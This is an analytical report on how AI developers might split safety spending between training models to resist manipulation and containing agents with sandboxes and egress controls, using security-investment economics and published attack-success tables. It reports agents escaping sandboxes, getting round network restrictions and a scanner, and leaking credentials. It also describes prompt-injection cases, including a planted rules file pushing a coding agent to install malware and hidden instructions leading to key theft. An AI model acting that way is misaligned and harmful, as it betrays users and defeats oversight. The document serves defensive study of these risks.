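# Dividing safety spending between robust models and the containment around them

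## The two layers of defence and the budget they share

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It reads files and web pages, decides what to do next, and runs commands or sends requests on a user's behalf. The user's instructions and a stranger's text reach the model through the same channel, so the stranger can sometimes get the model to follow their instructions. A developer with a limited safety budget can train the model to resist such manipulation, or can limit what a manipulated model can reach. Large developers do both and have to decide how to divide the budget between them.

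### A planted file

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a coding agent working in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The folder held a text file of a kind that coding agents read at startup and treat as rules for the job. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it told the agent to install a software package that was malware. The agent tried to install it, and the firm's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. Had the attack succeeded, the attacker could have run programs on the machine or taken the agent's login token, and with it the user's account. The firm sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in the story, but the incident was not a fluke. According to the VPNLab article *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the attacker's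 command in more than 90% of Forever Security's own tests.

Several defences could have stopped this attack. The model might have detected that the installation had nothing to do with the user's task, and training can make that more likely. A separate model screening incoming files might have flagged the text. If both failed, a rule allowing only approved packages would still have stopped the installation, and a login token stored out of the agent's reach would have stayed safe even after the malware ran. These last two measures work even when the attacker has completely fooled the agent. The block that saved this customer depended on the package already being known to be malicious, and the campaign behind that package had gone unnoticed for roughly two years.

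*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which both kinds of defence failed. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read the developer's secret keys. The product asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its designers had mistakenly exempted one network utility, and the attack used it to send the keys off the machine.

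### Learned judgement and enforced limits

The model layer includes every defence that relies on learned judgement. One part is trained resistance, the model's learned tendency to refuse or ignore manipulative input. The other part is learned safeguards, which screen a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. These safeguards are classifiers, which are models trained to sort harmful material from harmless, and probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Containment means enforced limits on what an AI system can reach or do, whatever the model decides. Examples are a sandbox that closes off most of a computer and egress control, which limits where data and requests may leave a system.

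The two layers fail in different ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes model-layer measures as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it is capable of doing. Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier that approves or blocks commands, belongs to the model layer even though a blocked command does not run, because it has to judge each action and misses about 17% of the overeager ones it is meant to catch. A sandbox involves no such judgement. It fails when someone builds or configures it wrongly, or writes a rule that permits more than they intended. A sandbox therefore depends on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold.

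Human approval fits neither layer well. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure is not an error rate, but the company also saw users' attention fall as requests piled up. Because a tired reviewer can miss harmful requests, human approval is then more like an imperfect classifier than a hard barrier.

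Authors disagree about which layer classifiers belong to. Anthropic counts them with the model, as does the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), which lists safety classifiers among the ways to harden a model. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) uses "model-level" only for defences that modify the model itself and counts trained injection detectors as runtime defences. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists "system level safety classifiers" separately from trained refusals. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels (model, text and system) and allows a language model to act as a judge within the system level, but only if it sees narrow, structured inputs.

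This report groups classifiers with the model because the right text can fool either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks tuned separately against a model and its guard got past the pair together. Classifiers could also be counted as part of the surrounding system, since a developer can replace one without retraining the main model. The choice affects the numbers, because a published attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their aim, for a stated number of attempts) may describe a bare model or a model with its classifiers running. Where developers publish both rates, this report includes both.

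Containment has the longer history. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for guarding stored information against unauthorised use. Two of them are least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions its task needs, and complete mediation, which checks every request. Its glossary also has a word for the problem of the agent and the login token, "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it cannot release them. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not caught on.

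The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), with far more powerful machines in mind. Capability control limits what an AI can do. Motivation selection works by "influencing what the AI wants to do", as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* puts it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* lists boxing, stunting and tripwires as methods of capability control and says they may only stall a superintelligence, though it acknowledges that this could be too pessimistic. Bostrom's distinction matches the two layers only loosely. Trained resistance is a modest kind of motivation selection, but an external classifier would count as capability control because it doesn't change what a model wants.

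### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, from a jailbreak (input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse) to a destructive command that the user did not understand. Model misbehaviour can happen without anyone intending harm. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, collected the computer's variables in bulk and leaked live passwords. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task. External attackers use prompt injection (instructions hidden in content an agent reads), as with the planted file, or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

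The categories can overlap. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee by email into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid a theft of credentials among routine steps. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. This result comes from one well-made prompt and can't be generalised to others, but it shows how little evidence a model's learned judgement has to go on when a legitimate user enters an outsider's instructions. Anthropic believes that only the environment could have prevented the theft, through limits on outgoing traffic and on which files the agent could open.

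Containment can limit harm regardless of its cause. If credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can take them out of it, whether the trouble began with a user, the model or an attacker. But containment doesn't prevent some harms that require no access to outside systems. A user who wants dangerous information from a chatbot needs only the reply, which a sandbox doesn't block. Trained refusals and classifiers have to provide nearly all the protection against that risk.

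### The loss equation

Anthropic describes the risk of a deployment as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage it could do. Splitting the likelihood by layer gives:

expected loss = attack rate × probability that the model is misled × probability that containment then fails × damage

or, in symbols,

*L* = *λ* × P(*M*) × P(*C* | *M*) × *D*

Here *λ* is the number of attacks in a period, *M* the event that an attack misleads the model, *C* the event that containment fails, and *D* the average loss when both happen. The upright bar means "given that". Each of the three sources of risk has its own four values, and the total loss is the sum over all three. For misuse, "misled" means the model complies with a harmful request. For misbehaviour, *λ* is the number of tasks that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and P(*M*) is the chance that it does.

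To illustrate the equation with invented figures, suppose an agent meets 1,000 poisoned files a year, one in a hundred misleads it, containment then fails one time in ten, and each breach costs $50,000. On average, the agent is misled ten times a year and one of those runs leads to a breach, for an expected annual loss of $50,000. Halving either probability saves $25,000 a year, so the choice between them depends on which is cheaper to halve.

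Spending on the model layer lowers P(*M*). Containment can lower two terms. An egress control reduces the chance that stolen data gets out, and read-only access to a database reduces *D*, the damage from an agent that has already gone wrong. The upper limit on *D* is the blast radius, the most damage a system could do if it were misled or misbehaved.

The success rate to use in the equation depends on what *λ* counts. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, while adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the defence responds, succeeded 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts. The smaller figure is right if *λ* counts single attempts, and the larger if it counts persistent attackers.

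The probability of containment failure is conditional on the model having gone wrong, because containment that works in ordinary use may not work then. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) relays a finding by the firm Prompt Armor that a misled agent could upload a user's files through that address into an attacker's account. Measured against everyday traffic, the list would have looked close to perfect, but it failed against a misled model because the attacker had chosen an approved address in advance. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

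A model may also work against its containment without any attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards switched off, got round their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The restrictions covered direct connections but not what the package service could fetch for the agents, which is a lapse in complete mediation. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that set out to circumvent a scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. An agent that enters a forbidden folder by mistake is much easier to stop. P(*C* | *M*) therefore depends on what caused the model to misbehave,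 and a containment test that uses only clumsy or random violations will tend to understate it.

The equation leaves out attacks that bypass the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The model's judgement played no part in these flaws, so they add to the loss a separate term that no amount of training reduces.

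### What the budget consists of

The budget consists of staff, computing power, delay and lost usefulness. Only staff and computing appear plainly in a developer's accounts.

Staff costs differ between the two layers. Training a model to resist manipulation benefits every product that uses the model, while Anthropic's three main agent products each needed their own containment design because their users and access differ. Anthropic says its engineers have put the most effort into containment. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* points out that changing a model requires access to its parameters, so a firm that rents a closed model can add classifiers and containment but cannot change the model's trained resistance.

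Defences use computing power during training and each time the system runs. A classifier that inspects everything an agent's tools return adds computation and delay to each step, although Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do the inspecting. Containment also uses computing power. A full virtual machine, which simulates a computer with its own operating system, takes longer to start than a light sandbox.

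Delay can be expensive for a company competing with others. OpenAI paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, restarted it on 28 August 2026, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It also paused internal use of the model that had got around the scanner until the safeguards were rebuilt. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released.

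Lost usefulness is the hardest drawback to see. Auto mode wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but strict isolation can reduce usefulness much more. CaMeL, a defence discussed by Xiang and colleagues, fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. This prevents an attacker's text from altering the plan, but it also prevents the agent from revising the plan after a genuine error message, so a missing software component may halt the job. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for such defences, require a change of plan or policy along the way, so scores on it probably understate how much rigid containment reduces usefulness in ordinary work.

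## How much to spend and how to divide it

A developer has to decide how much to spend on safety and how to divide that spending between the layers. Economists have studied the total for more than twenty years. They have written much less about the division, but the same tools give a rule for it.

### The size of the budget

Most of this work starts from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a model of a firm that protects one set of information. The vulnerability *v* is the probability of a breach as things stand, and *L* is the loss if the breach happens, so the firm expects to lose *vL*. The firm can spend a further amount *z*, on top of whatever it spends already, and this lowers the probability of a breach to *S*(*z*, *v*). For an AI agent, *v* is the chance that an attack gets past both layers, which was P(*M*) × P(*C* | *M*) in the loss equation.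 *L* is what the developer would lose if every attack in the period succeeded, or *λ* × *D*. (The loss equation used the letter *L* for the expected loss, which is *vL* here.)

Gordon and Loeb make a few assumptions about *S*. Spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at *v*, and information that nobody can breach stays that way. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, without ever reaching zero. They worked with two classes of function that behave like this:

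Class I: *S* = *v* / (1 + *az*)^*α*

Class II: *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1)

The constants *a* and *α* measure how productive the spending is. The firm's net benefit is (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*, the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. This is greatest when one more dollar would save exactly one dollar of expected loss:

−(∂*S*/∂*z*) × *L* = 1

Gordon and Loeb found that, for both classes, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, *vL*.

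The limit is easiest to derive in Class II, where each dollar removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk. The breach probability then equals *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), with *k* = *a* ln(1/*v*). Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*u*)/*u*, where *u* = *kvL*, and the share peaks at 1/*e* when *u* = *e*. At that peak, a firm with an expected loss of $1 million would spend $368,000, still expect to lose another $368,000, and come out $264,000 ahead. It would spend less if its money were more productive, because it would need less to reduce the risk, and also if its money were less productive, because further spending would stop being worthwhile sooner. Class I has a lower limit, which is 25% when *α* = 1.

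The hypothetical agent in the previous section had an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Its developer should therefore spend at most about $18,400 a year on further protection across both layers, and possibly far less. Since the Gordon–Loeb model covers a single period, the cost of a control that lasts three years should be compared with three years of losses.

More vulnerable information does not always deserve more money. In an example from Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a hypothetical manufacturer protects its databases in steps of $1 million, as long as each step saves at least that much. For databases worth $100 million, it spends $4 million on one with a 20% chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance. The example assumes that spending reduces the chance of a breach faster on more vulnerable databases. The first $3 million cuts the expected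 loss on the more vulnerable one from $80 million to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would save only about $0.6 million.

### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. The counterexample uses the function *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the price of removing the threat completely. As *k* falls towards 2, the best level of spending can get arbitrarily close to half of the expected loss. With *k* = 3, a firm that could remove an expected loss of $1 million for $1.33 million should spend about $444,000, or 44% of the expected loss.

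The function's first form breaks one of the original assumptions, because spending *b* reduces the probability to zero. Willemson then replaced the last stretch of the curve, beyond the best level of spending, with one that approaches zero but never reaches it. With this change, the 50% counterexample satisfies every original assumption, and the best level of spending stays the same. A more extreme version drops the requirement that the second derivative of *S* be continuous. This lets *k* fall towards 1, and the best level of spending can then approach 100% of the expected loss.

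In Willemson's function, unlike in Classes I and II, each additional dollar removes a rising percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches *b*. That percentage is constant in Class II and falls in Class I. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the 37% limit to a large array of other functions. The limit holds if the percentage never rises with spending, which means that ln *S* is convex in *z*. If both layers meet this condition, so does the best combination of them, and the limit then covers their joint budget.

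Containment may sometimes violate the condition behind the 37% limit. If an attacker can find whichever exit is still open, closing nine of ten exits removes little of the risk, and closing the last removes nearly all of it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires checking every request, fits that situation. A developer facing it could be right to spend more than 37% of the expected loss, but would waste most of the money by closing only nine exits.

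Other critics keep the curve but change the setting. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who weigh their own costs and gains, and finds that a defender may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) models a firm over several periods, allows sudden jumps in the breach probability, and finds that a coming change in technology can lower the best level of spending. The 37% figure is therefore a useful check on a budget that looks extravagant, but it is a weak argument against a well-justified one.

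### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

Spending in the Gordon–Loeb model affects only the probability of a breach. Thirty years earlier, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker had distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Courbage, Peter and colleagues still define the terms this way in *Prevention and Precaution*. A burglar alarm is self-protection, while a sprinkler system is self-insurance because it limits the damage after a fire starts.

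Spending on the model layer is self-protection, because it lowers only P(*M*). Containment includes both self-protection, such as egress control, and self-insurance, such as read-only access to a database. These labels depend on what counts as a loss. If every misled model counted as a loss in itself, all containment would be self-insurance.

For a developer that cares only about average losses, it makes no difference whether spending reduces the probability of a breach or the damage from one, because halving either halves the expected loss. The distinction matters to a developer that could go bankrupt. Suppose a company with $6 million in reserve faces a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10 million, and the same spending would halve either the chance or the loss. Its expected loss falls from $100,000 to $50,000 either way. But halving the chance still leaves a 1-in-200 chance of bankruptcy, while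 halving the loss to $5 million means the company would survive a breach.

Self-protection has a further drawback for cautious people, because spending on it makes the bad outcome less likely but also slightly worse. *The economics of self‑protection* (Peter, 2024) sets out the standard version of Ehrlich and Becker's model, in which someone with wealth *w* who spends *e* on prevention ends up with *w* − *e* if no loss occurs, and with *w* − *e* minus the loss if one does. A greater dislike of risk therefore doesn't always lead people to buy more self-protection. A developer that fears ruin should put a larger share of its spending into controls that limit the damage than average outcomes alone would suggest.

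Peter also notes that different kinds of self-protection can either replace or reinforce one another. In the loss equation they replace one another, so improving the model saves less when containment is better. Halving the rate at which attacks mislead the invented agent saves $25,000 a year if containment fails one time in ten, but $2,500 if it fails one time in a hundred.

### Dividing a fixed budget

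Economists have published little on how to divide the spending. Peter remarks that few models in the literature on self-protection include several kinds of effort. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* studies a different division, between protection that a whole network shares and self-insurance that benefits only the buyer. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, describe two extensions of the Gordon–Loeb model that come closer. Matsuura's version multiplies the probability of a threat by the probability that it succeeds, but a single sum of money lowers both, so there is nothing to divide. Farrow and Szanton's version handles several targets under a limited budget and also lets spending reduce the size of the loss.

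With two layers, let *x* be the spending on the model and *y* the spending on containment, where *x* + *y* = *B*, the total budget. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an attack misleads the model, and *q*(*y*) the probability that containment then fails. If *L* is the loss when both fail, the expected loss is *p*(*x*) × *q*(*y*) × *L*. This formula assumes that the layers are independent, which they may not be, and covers one deployment in isolation.

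Because the loss is a product, a 10% cut in either probability cuts the loss by 10%. What matters is therefore the percentage of a layer's remaining failures that the next dollar would remove. If that percentage is higher for containment, moving a dollar from the model to containment lowers the loss. When each dollar removes a smaller percentage than the one before, the best split is the point where moving money no longer helps:

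−*p*′(*x*) / *p*(*x*) = −*q*′(*y*) / *q*(*y*)

where the prime marks the rate of change with spending.

Suppose first that both layers have exponential returns, with *p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*ax*) and *q* = *q*₀*e*^(−*by*), where *p*₀ and *q*₀ are the failure rates before any spending. The expected loss is *p*₀*q*₀*L* × *e*^(−(*ax* + *by*)). Each dollar spent on a layer removes a fixed percentage of that layer's remaining failures. If containment is the better buy for the first dollar, it is still the better buy for the last, so the whole budget should go to the layer with the larger constant, *a* or *b*. Suppose each unit of money halves the model's failures if spent on the model, or cuts containment's failures by two thirds if spent on containment. Ten units spent on containment reduce the loss to 1/59,049 of its starting value. An even split reduces it to 1/7,776, and spending everything on the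 model reduces it to 1/1,024.

Constant percentages are a strong assumption, since developers usually fix the cheapest problems first. Class I curves allow for this:

*p* = *p*₀ / (1 + *ax*)^*α* and *q* = *q*₀ / (1 + *by*)^*β*

The next dollar now removes a share *αa*/(1 + *ax*) of the model's remaining failures, or *βb*/(1 + *by*) of containment's. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the rule for the split:

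(*x* + 1/*a*) / (*y* + 1/*b*) = *α* / *β*

Combined with *x* + *y* = *B*, this becomes

*x* = *α*/(*α* + *β*) × (*B* + 1/*a* + 1/*b*) − 1/*a*

If the answer is negative, the model layer gets nothing, and if it is larger than *B*, the model layer gets everything.

With *a* = *b* = 1, *α* = 1, *β* = 2 and a budget of 10, the formula gives 12/3 − 1 = 3 for the model and leaves 7 for containment. The model's failure rate falls to 1/4 of its starting value and containment's to 1/64, so the expected loss falls to 1/256. The loss would fall to 1/216 with an even split, 1/121 with everything spent on containment, and 1/11 with everything spent on the model.

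Buying one unit at a time, each for the layer where it would remove the larger share of failures, leads to the same answer. The first unit would remove 75% of containment's failures or 50% of the model's, so it goes to containment. The second also goes to containment, where it would remove 56% of the remaining failures. A third unit there would remove only 44%, so it goes to the model instead. After ten purchases, the model has 3 units and containment has 7. A developer can follow this procedure without knowing the whole curve, as long as it can estimate what the next purchase in each layer would achieve.

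Small errors in the split raise the loss only slightly. Dividing the money 4 and 6 leaves 1/245 of the loss, and 2 and 8 leaves 1/243, both within about 5% of the minimum. Even an equal split leaves a loss only 19% above the minimum. Spending far too little on a layer raises the loss much more. For example, spending the whole budget on the model leaves 23 times the minimum loss.

The exponents *α* and *β* affect the split more than *a* and *b* do. Doubling *a*, which makes early spending on the model more effective, raises the model's share of the ten units from 3 to about 3.3. Doubling *α*, which makes the model's returns decline more slowly as spending grows, raises its share to 5. As the budget becomes very large, the split approaches *α* : *β*, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

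The rule fails if both layers behave like Willemson's function, with each dollar removing a higher percentage than the last. The split that equalizes returns is then the worst one, and the developer should put everything into one layer.

### Why the leakier layer may not be the better buy

The rule for the split does not depend on the starting failure rates *p*₀ and *q*₀ or on *L*. They multiply the expected loss by the same factor however the developer divides the money, so they cancel out. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore divide it the same way for a model that fails often as for one that rarely fails, provided the next dollar removes the same percentage of failures in both cases.

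When a model lets more attacks through to containment, each improvement in containment also becomes more valuable.

The starting rates do affect the total. With the curves of the worked example, 10 units is the best budget when the expected loss before spending is 1,024 units, because at that point a little more spending would save only as much as it costs. That budget is about 1% of the expected loss, well under the 37% limit. If the model were twice as easy to mislead, the expected loss before spending would be 2,048 units and the best budget would rise to about 12.3 units, with 3.8 for the model and 8.5 for containment. Containment would get most of the increase even though only the model had become worse.

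The cancelling works only if a layer's starting failure rate doesn't affect how fast money improves it. In Class II it does. The constant *k* was *a* ln(1/*v*), so a layer improves faster if it already fails less often. If the model fails half the time, containment fails one time in ten, and *a* is the same for both, a dollar spent on containment has 3.3 times the effect, and the whole budget goes to the layer that was already stronger. The opposite happened for Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's manufacturer, because their example assumes that the weakest databases have the most easy fixes left.

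Cheap improvements are probably available for a model that nobody has trained against prompt injection, but probably not for one that still fails often after years of such training. A high failure rate in a layer is therefore a reason to look for cheap improvements, but the developer should spend more on that layer only if it finds some.

### A floor under one layer

On all these curves, a developer can lower a layer's failure rate as far as its budget allows, but spending may not reduce some failures at all. For example, more training might not have helped in Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee. Similarly, if one attack in ten bypasses the model's judgement, the model layer lets through at least 10% of attacks, however good its training. Containment has a minimum failure rate wherever a product needs an open channel that an attacker could also use.

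The worked example, with both starting failure rates set to 1, shows what a floor does. A 10% floor on the model's failure rate changes its curve from 1/(1 + *x*) to 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + *x*). A 5% floor on containment's failure rate changes its curve from 1/(1 + *y*)² to 0.05 + 0.95/(1 + *y*)². The table gives the share of the original expected loss that remains after spending ten units.

| Model / containment | No floor | 10% floor under the model | 5% floor under containment |
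|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 1/11 | 1/5.5 | 1/11 |
| 5 / 5 | 1/216 | 1/144 | 1/79 |
| 3 / 7 | 1/256 | 1/197 | 1/62 |
| 0 / 10 | 1/121 | 1/121 | 1/17 |
| Best split | 3 / 7, leaving 1/256 | 2.2 / 7.8, leaving 1/203 | 5.7 / 4.3, leaving 1/80 |

A floor on one layer's failure rate shifts spending to the other layer. A floor under the model shifts less than one unit, because the model was getting only three. A floor under containment reverses which layer gets more, even though containment's failure rate still falls faster at the start. Past a certain point, little of that failure rate is left for further spending to reduce.

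The effect is much larger when returns are exponential. In the earlier example, the best plan was to spend all ten units on containment. If containment's failure rate cannot go below 1%, that plan leaves about 1/100 of the loss instead of 1/59,049. The best plan is then to spend 3.7 units on containment and 6.3 on the model, which leaves about 1/2,900.

The floor is 100% in the most extreme case, such as containment when a user wants dangerous information from a chatbot. The model layer should then get the whole budget for that harm.

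### What nobody has measured well

Gordon and Loeb derived their model without using any data, according to lecture slides from Colorado State University. Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in either class matches a real system, and thought the right curve would depend heavily on the application. In a 2026 paper, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou restate the 37% limit for firms facing AI-driven attacks and acknowledge the practical difficulty. According to *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), the obstacles they list include extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach and the difficulty of pricing catastrophic losses and measuring what security spending achieves.

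The best-measured input for an AI developer is how often attacks mislead the model. But Anthropic's published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 describe a finished model and don't include the cost of reaching that level. A Class I curve has three unknowns for each layer, so a developer would need failure rates at three or more known levels of spending to fit one.

Containment's failure rate is harder to measure than the model's, since ordinary traffic reveals little about it. Someone has to test the controls with an agent that is trying to get past them, and repeat the test at different levels of spending. The number of attacks and the damage from the worst of them are also uncertain, but they affect only how much to spend in total, so a developer with a fixed budget can divide it without estimating them.

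A floor is the hardest input to detect early. Suppose containment follows the curve with the 5% floor, and a developer measures its failure rate after spending zero, one and two units. The results would be 100%, 29% and 16%. A Class I curve with no floor (*b* = 1.69, *β* = 1.26) passes through the same three points. The two curves separate only later, and at ten units the failure rate is 5.8% with the floor and 2.6% without it. In the exponential example, a developer that overlooked the 1% floor and spent everything on containment would have an expected loss 29 times higher than necessary.

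## What spending on the model buys

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each new model. The cards show how often attacks succeed against successive models, with and without learned safeguards running, but not what it cost to make the models resistant.

### How developers build resistance

A web page and the user's request reach the model through the same channel, so training has to teach the model to give the page less authority. One method is to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools, such as search results, last. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen those that conflicted. After enough examples, a model tends to use a web page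 as a source of facts without following instructions on it. The ranking doesn't help when an attacker's instruction arrives with the user's authority, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Developers also train models on simulated attacks. Anthropic trains its browser agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The company hides injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sound urgent or official. Its security researchers also attack the agent by hand, because Anthropic has found that people are consistently better than automated systems at discovering new kinds of attack.

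Learned safeguards add checks at two points. Before the model acts on a web page, file or tool result, a classifier or probe checks it for signs of an injected instruction, such as hidden text, an altered image or a deceptive button. After the model chooses an action, another classifier can block it before it runs. Anthropic's auto mode combines both checks. Separate classifiers screen for misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

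### The case for the model layer

An agent can do harm using only the permissions its task requires. An agent that answers a company's email has to read the inbox and send messages, often to people it has never written to. Suppose an attacker emails it instructions to forward last month's internal messages to an outside address. The agent's permissions allow both steps, and a fixed rule that separates this message from a reply to a new customer would be hard to write. Containment can reduce the damage, for example by limiting how many old messages the agent can open, but stopping this message takes a judgement about what the user wanted.

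Resistance trained into a model also helps protect every product that uses it, including agents that customers build with poor containment. Learned safeguards can work across many models too. When Anthropic improved the safeguards for its browser extension, it tested them on four models, giving the attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The new safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks by 80–86% on every model, from 13.8% to 1.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% on Claude Opus 4.5. The previous safeguards had cut it by 5–22%.

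Improving a model reduces losses in every product that uses it, so the rule for the split, which covered a single deployment, undervalues the model layer for a developer with many. If a developer has ten products with equal expected losses, cutting the model's failures by 5% saves as much across all ten as halving containment failures saves in one.

### Attack rates by model and surface

Anthropic tests its models in several kinds of environment, called surfaces. In coding, the agent works with files and commands. In computer use, it operates a graphical desktop, and in browser use, it reads and clicks through web pages. For coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that has learned from experience which injections work.

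The table draws on Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in browser use.

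| Model | Surface | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8%; 78.6% | 9.7%; 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 0.49%; 11 of 389 | 0.08%; 3 of 389 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
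| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Every row except Opus 4.6 in the browser shows a model with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts). The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rows come from the July card. In the later tests, "safeguards" means probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and all of auto mode in the browser tests. Fable 5.1's coding results mostly reflect a weaker fallback model, which answered 95% of the requests after a misuse classifier triggered.

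Comparisons within one system card are more reliable than comparisons between cards, because the attackers and scenarios change from one card to the next. So Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding does not show that it was more resistant to attack than Opus 5.

The jump in attack success against Opus 4.6, from 0% in coding to 78.6% in computer use, reflects a stronger attacker as well as a setting that is harder to defend. Anthropic had obtained the new attacker for computer use because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had already held the previous one to 0%. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also held that older attacker to 0%. VentureBeat reported Opus 4.6's figures correctly but wrongly described the coding and computer-use results as the same attack moved to a new setting.

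Two of the browser figures are also easy to misread. Opus 4.8's 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and at least one attack worked in 63% of the scenarios. Opus 5 had no successful attacks across 129 scenarios with auto mode on, but attackers succeeded in 11 of them with the safeguards off. The zero also leaves some uncertainty, since a system that fails in 2.3% of scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing 129 in a row.

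Developers differ widely in how well their models resist attacks. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions, and its September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. According to Anthropic, most of the other models fell between 24% and 53%. The test conditions were not identical, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Still, a developer at the upper end of that range can probably make cheap improvements.

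### Training and safeguards compared

The July card has the closest comparison between a better-trained model and added safeguards. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, with safeguards off for both, cut successful attempts by 92% in coding, 92% in computer use and 88% in the browser. Keeping Opus 4.8 and adding safeguards cut them by 70% in coding, 28% in computer use and 99.7% in the browser.

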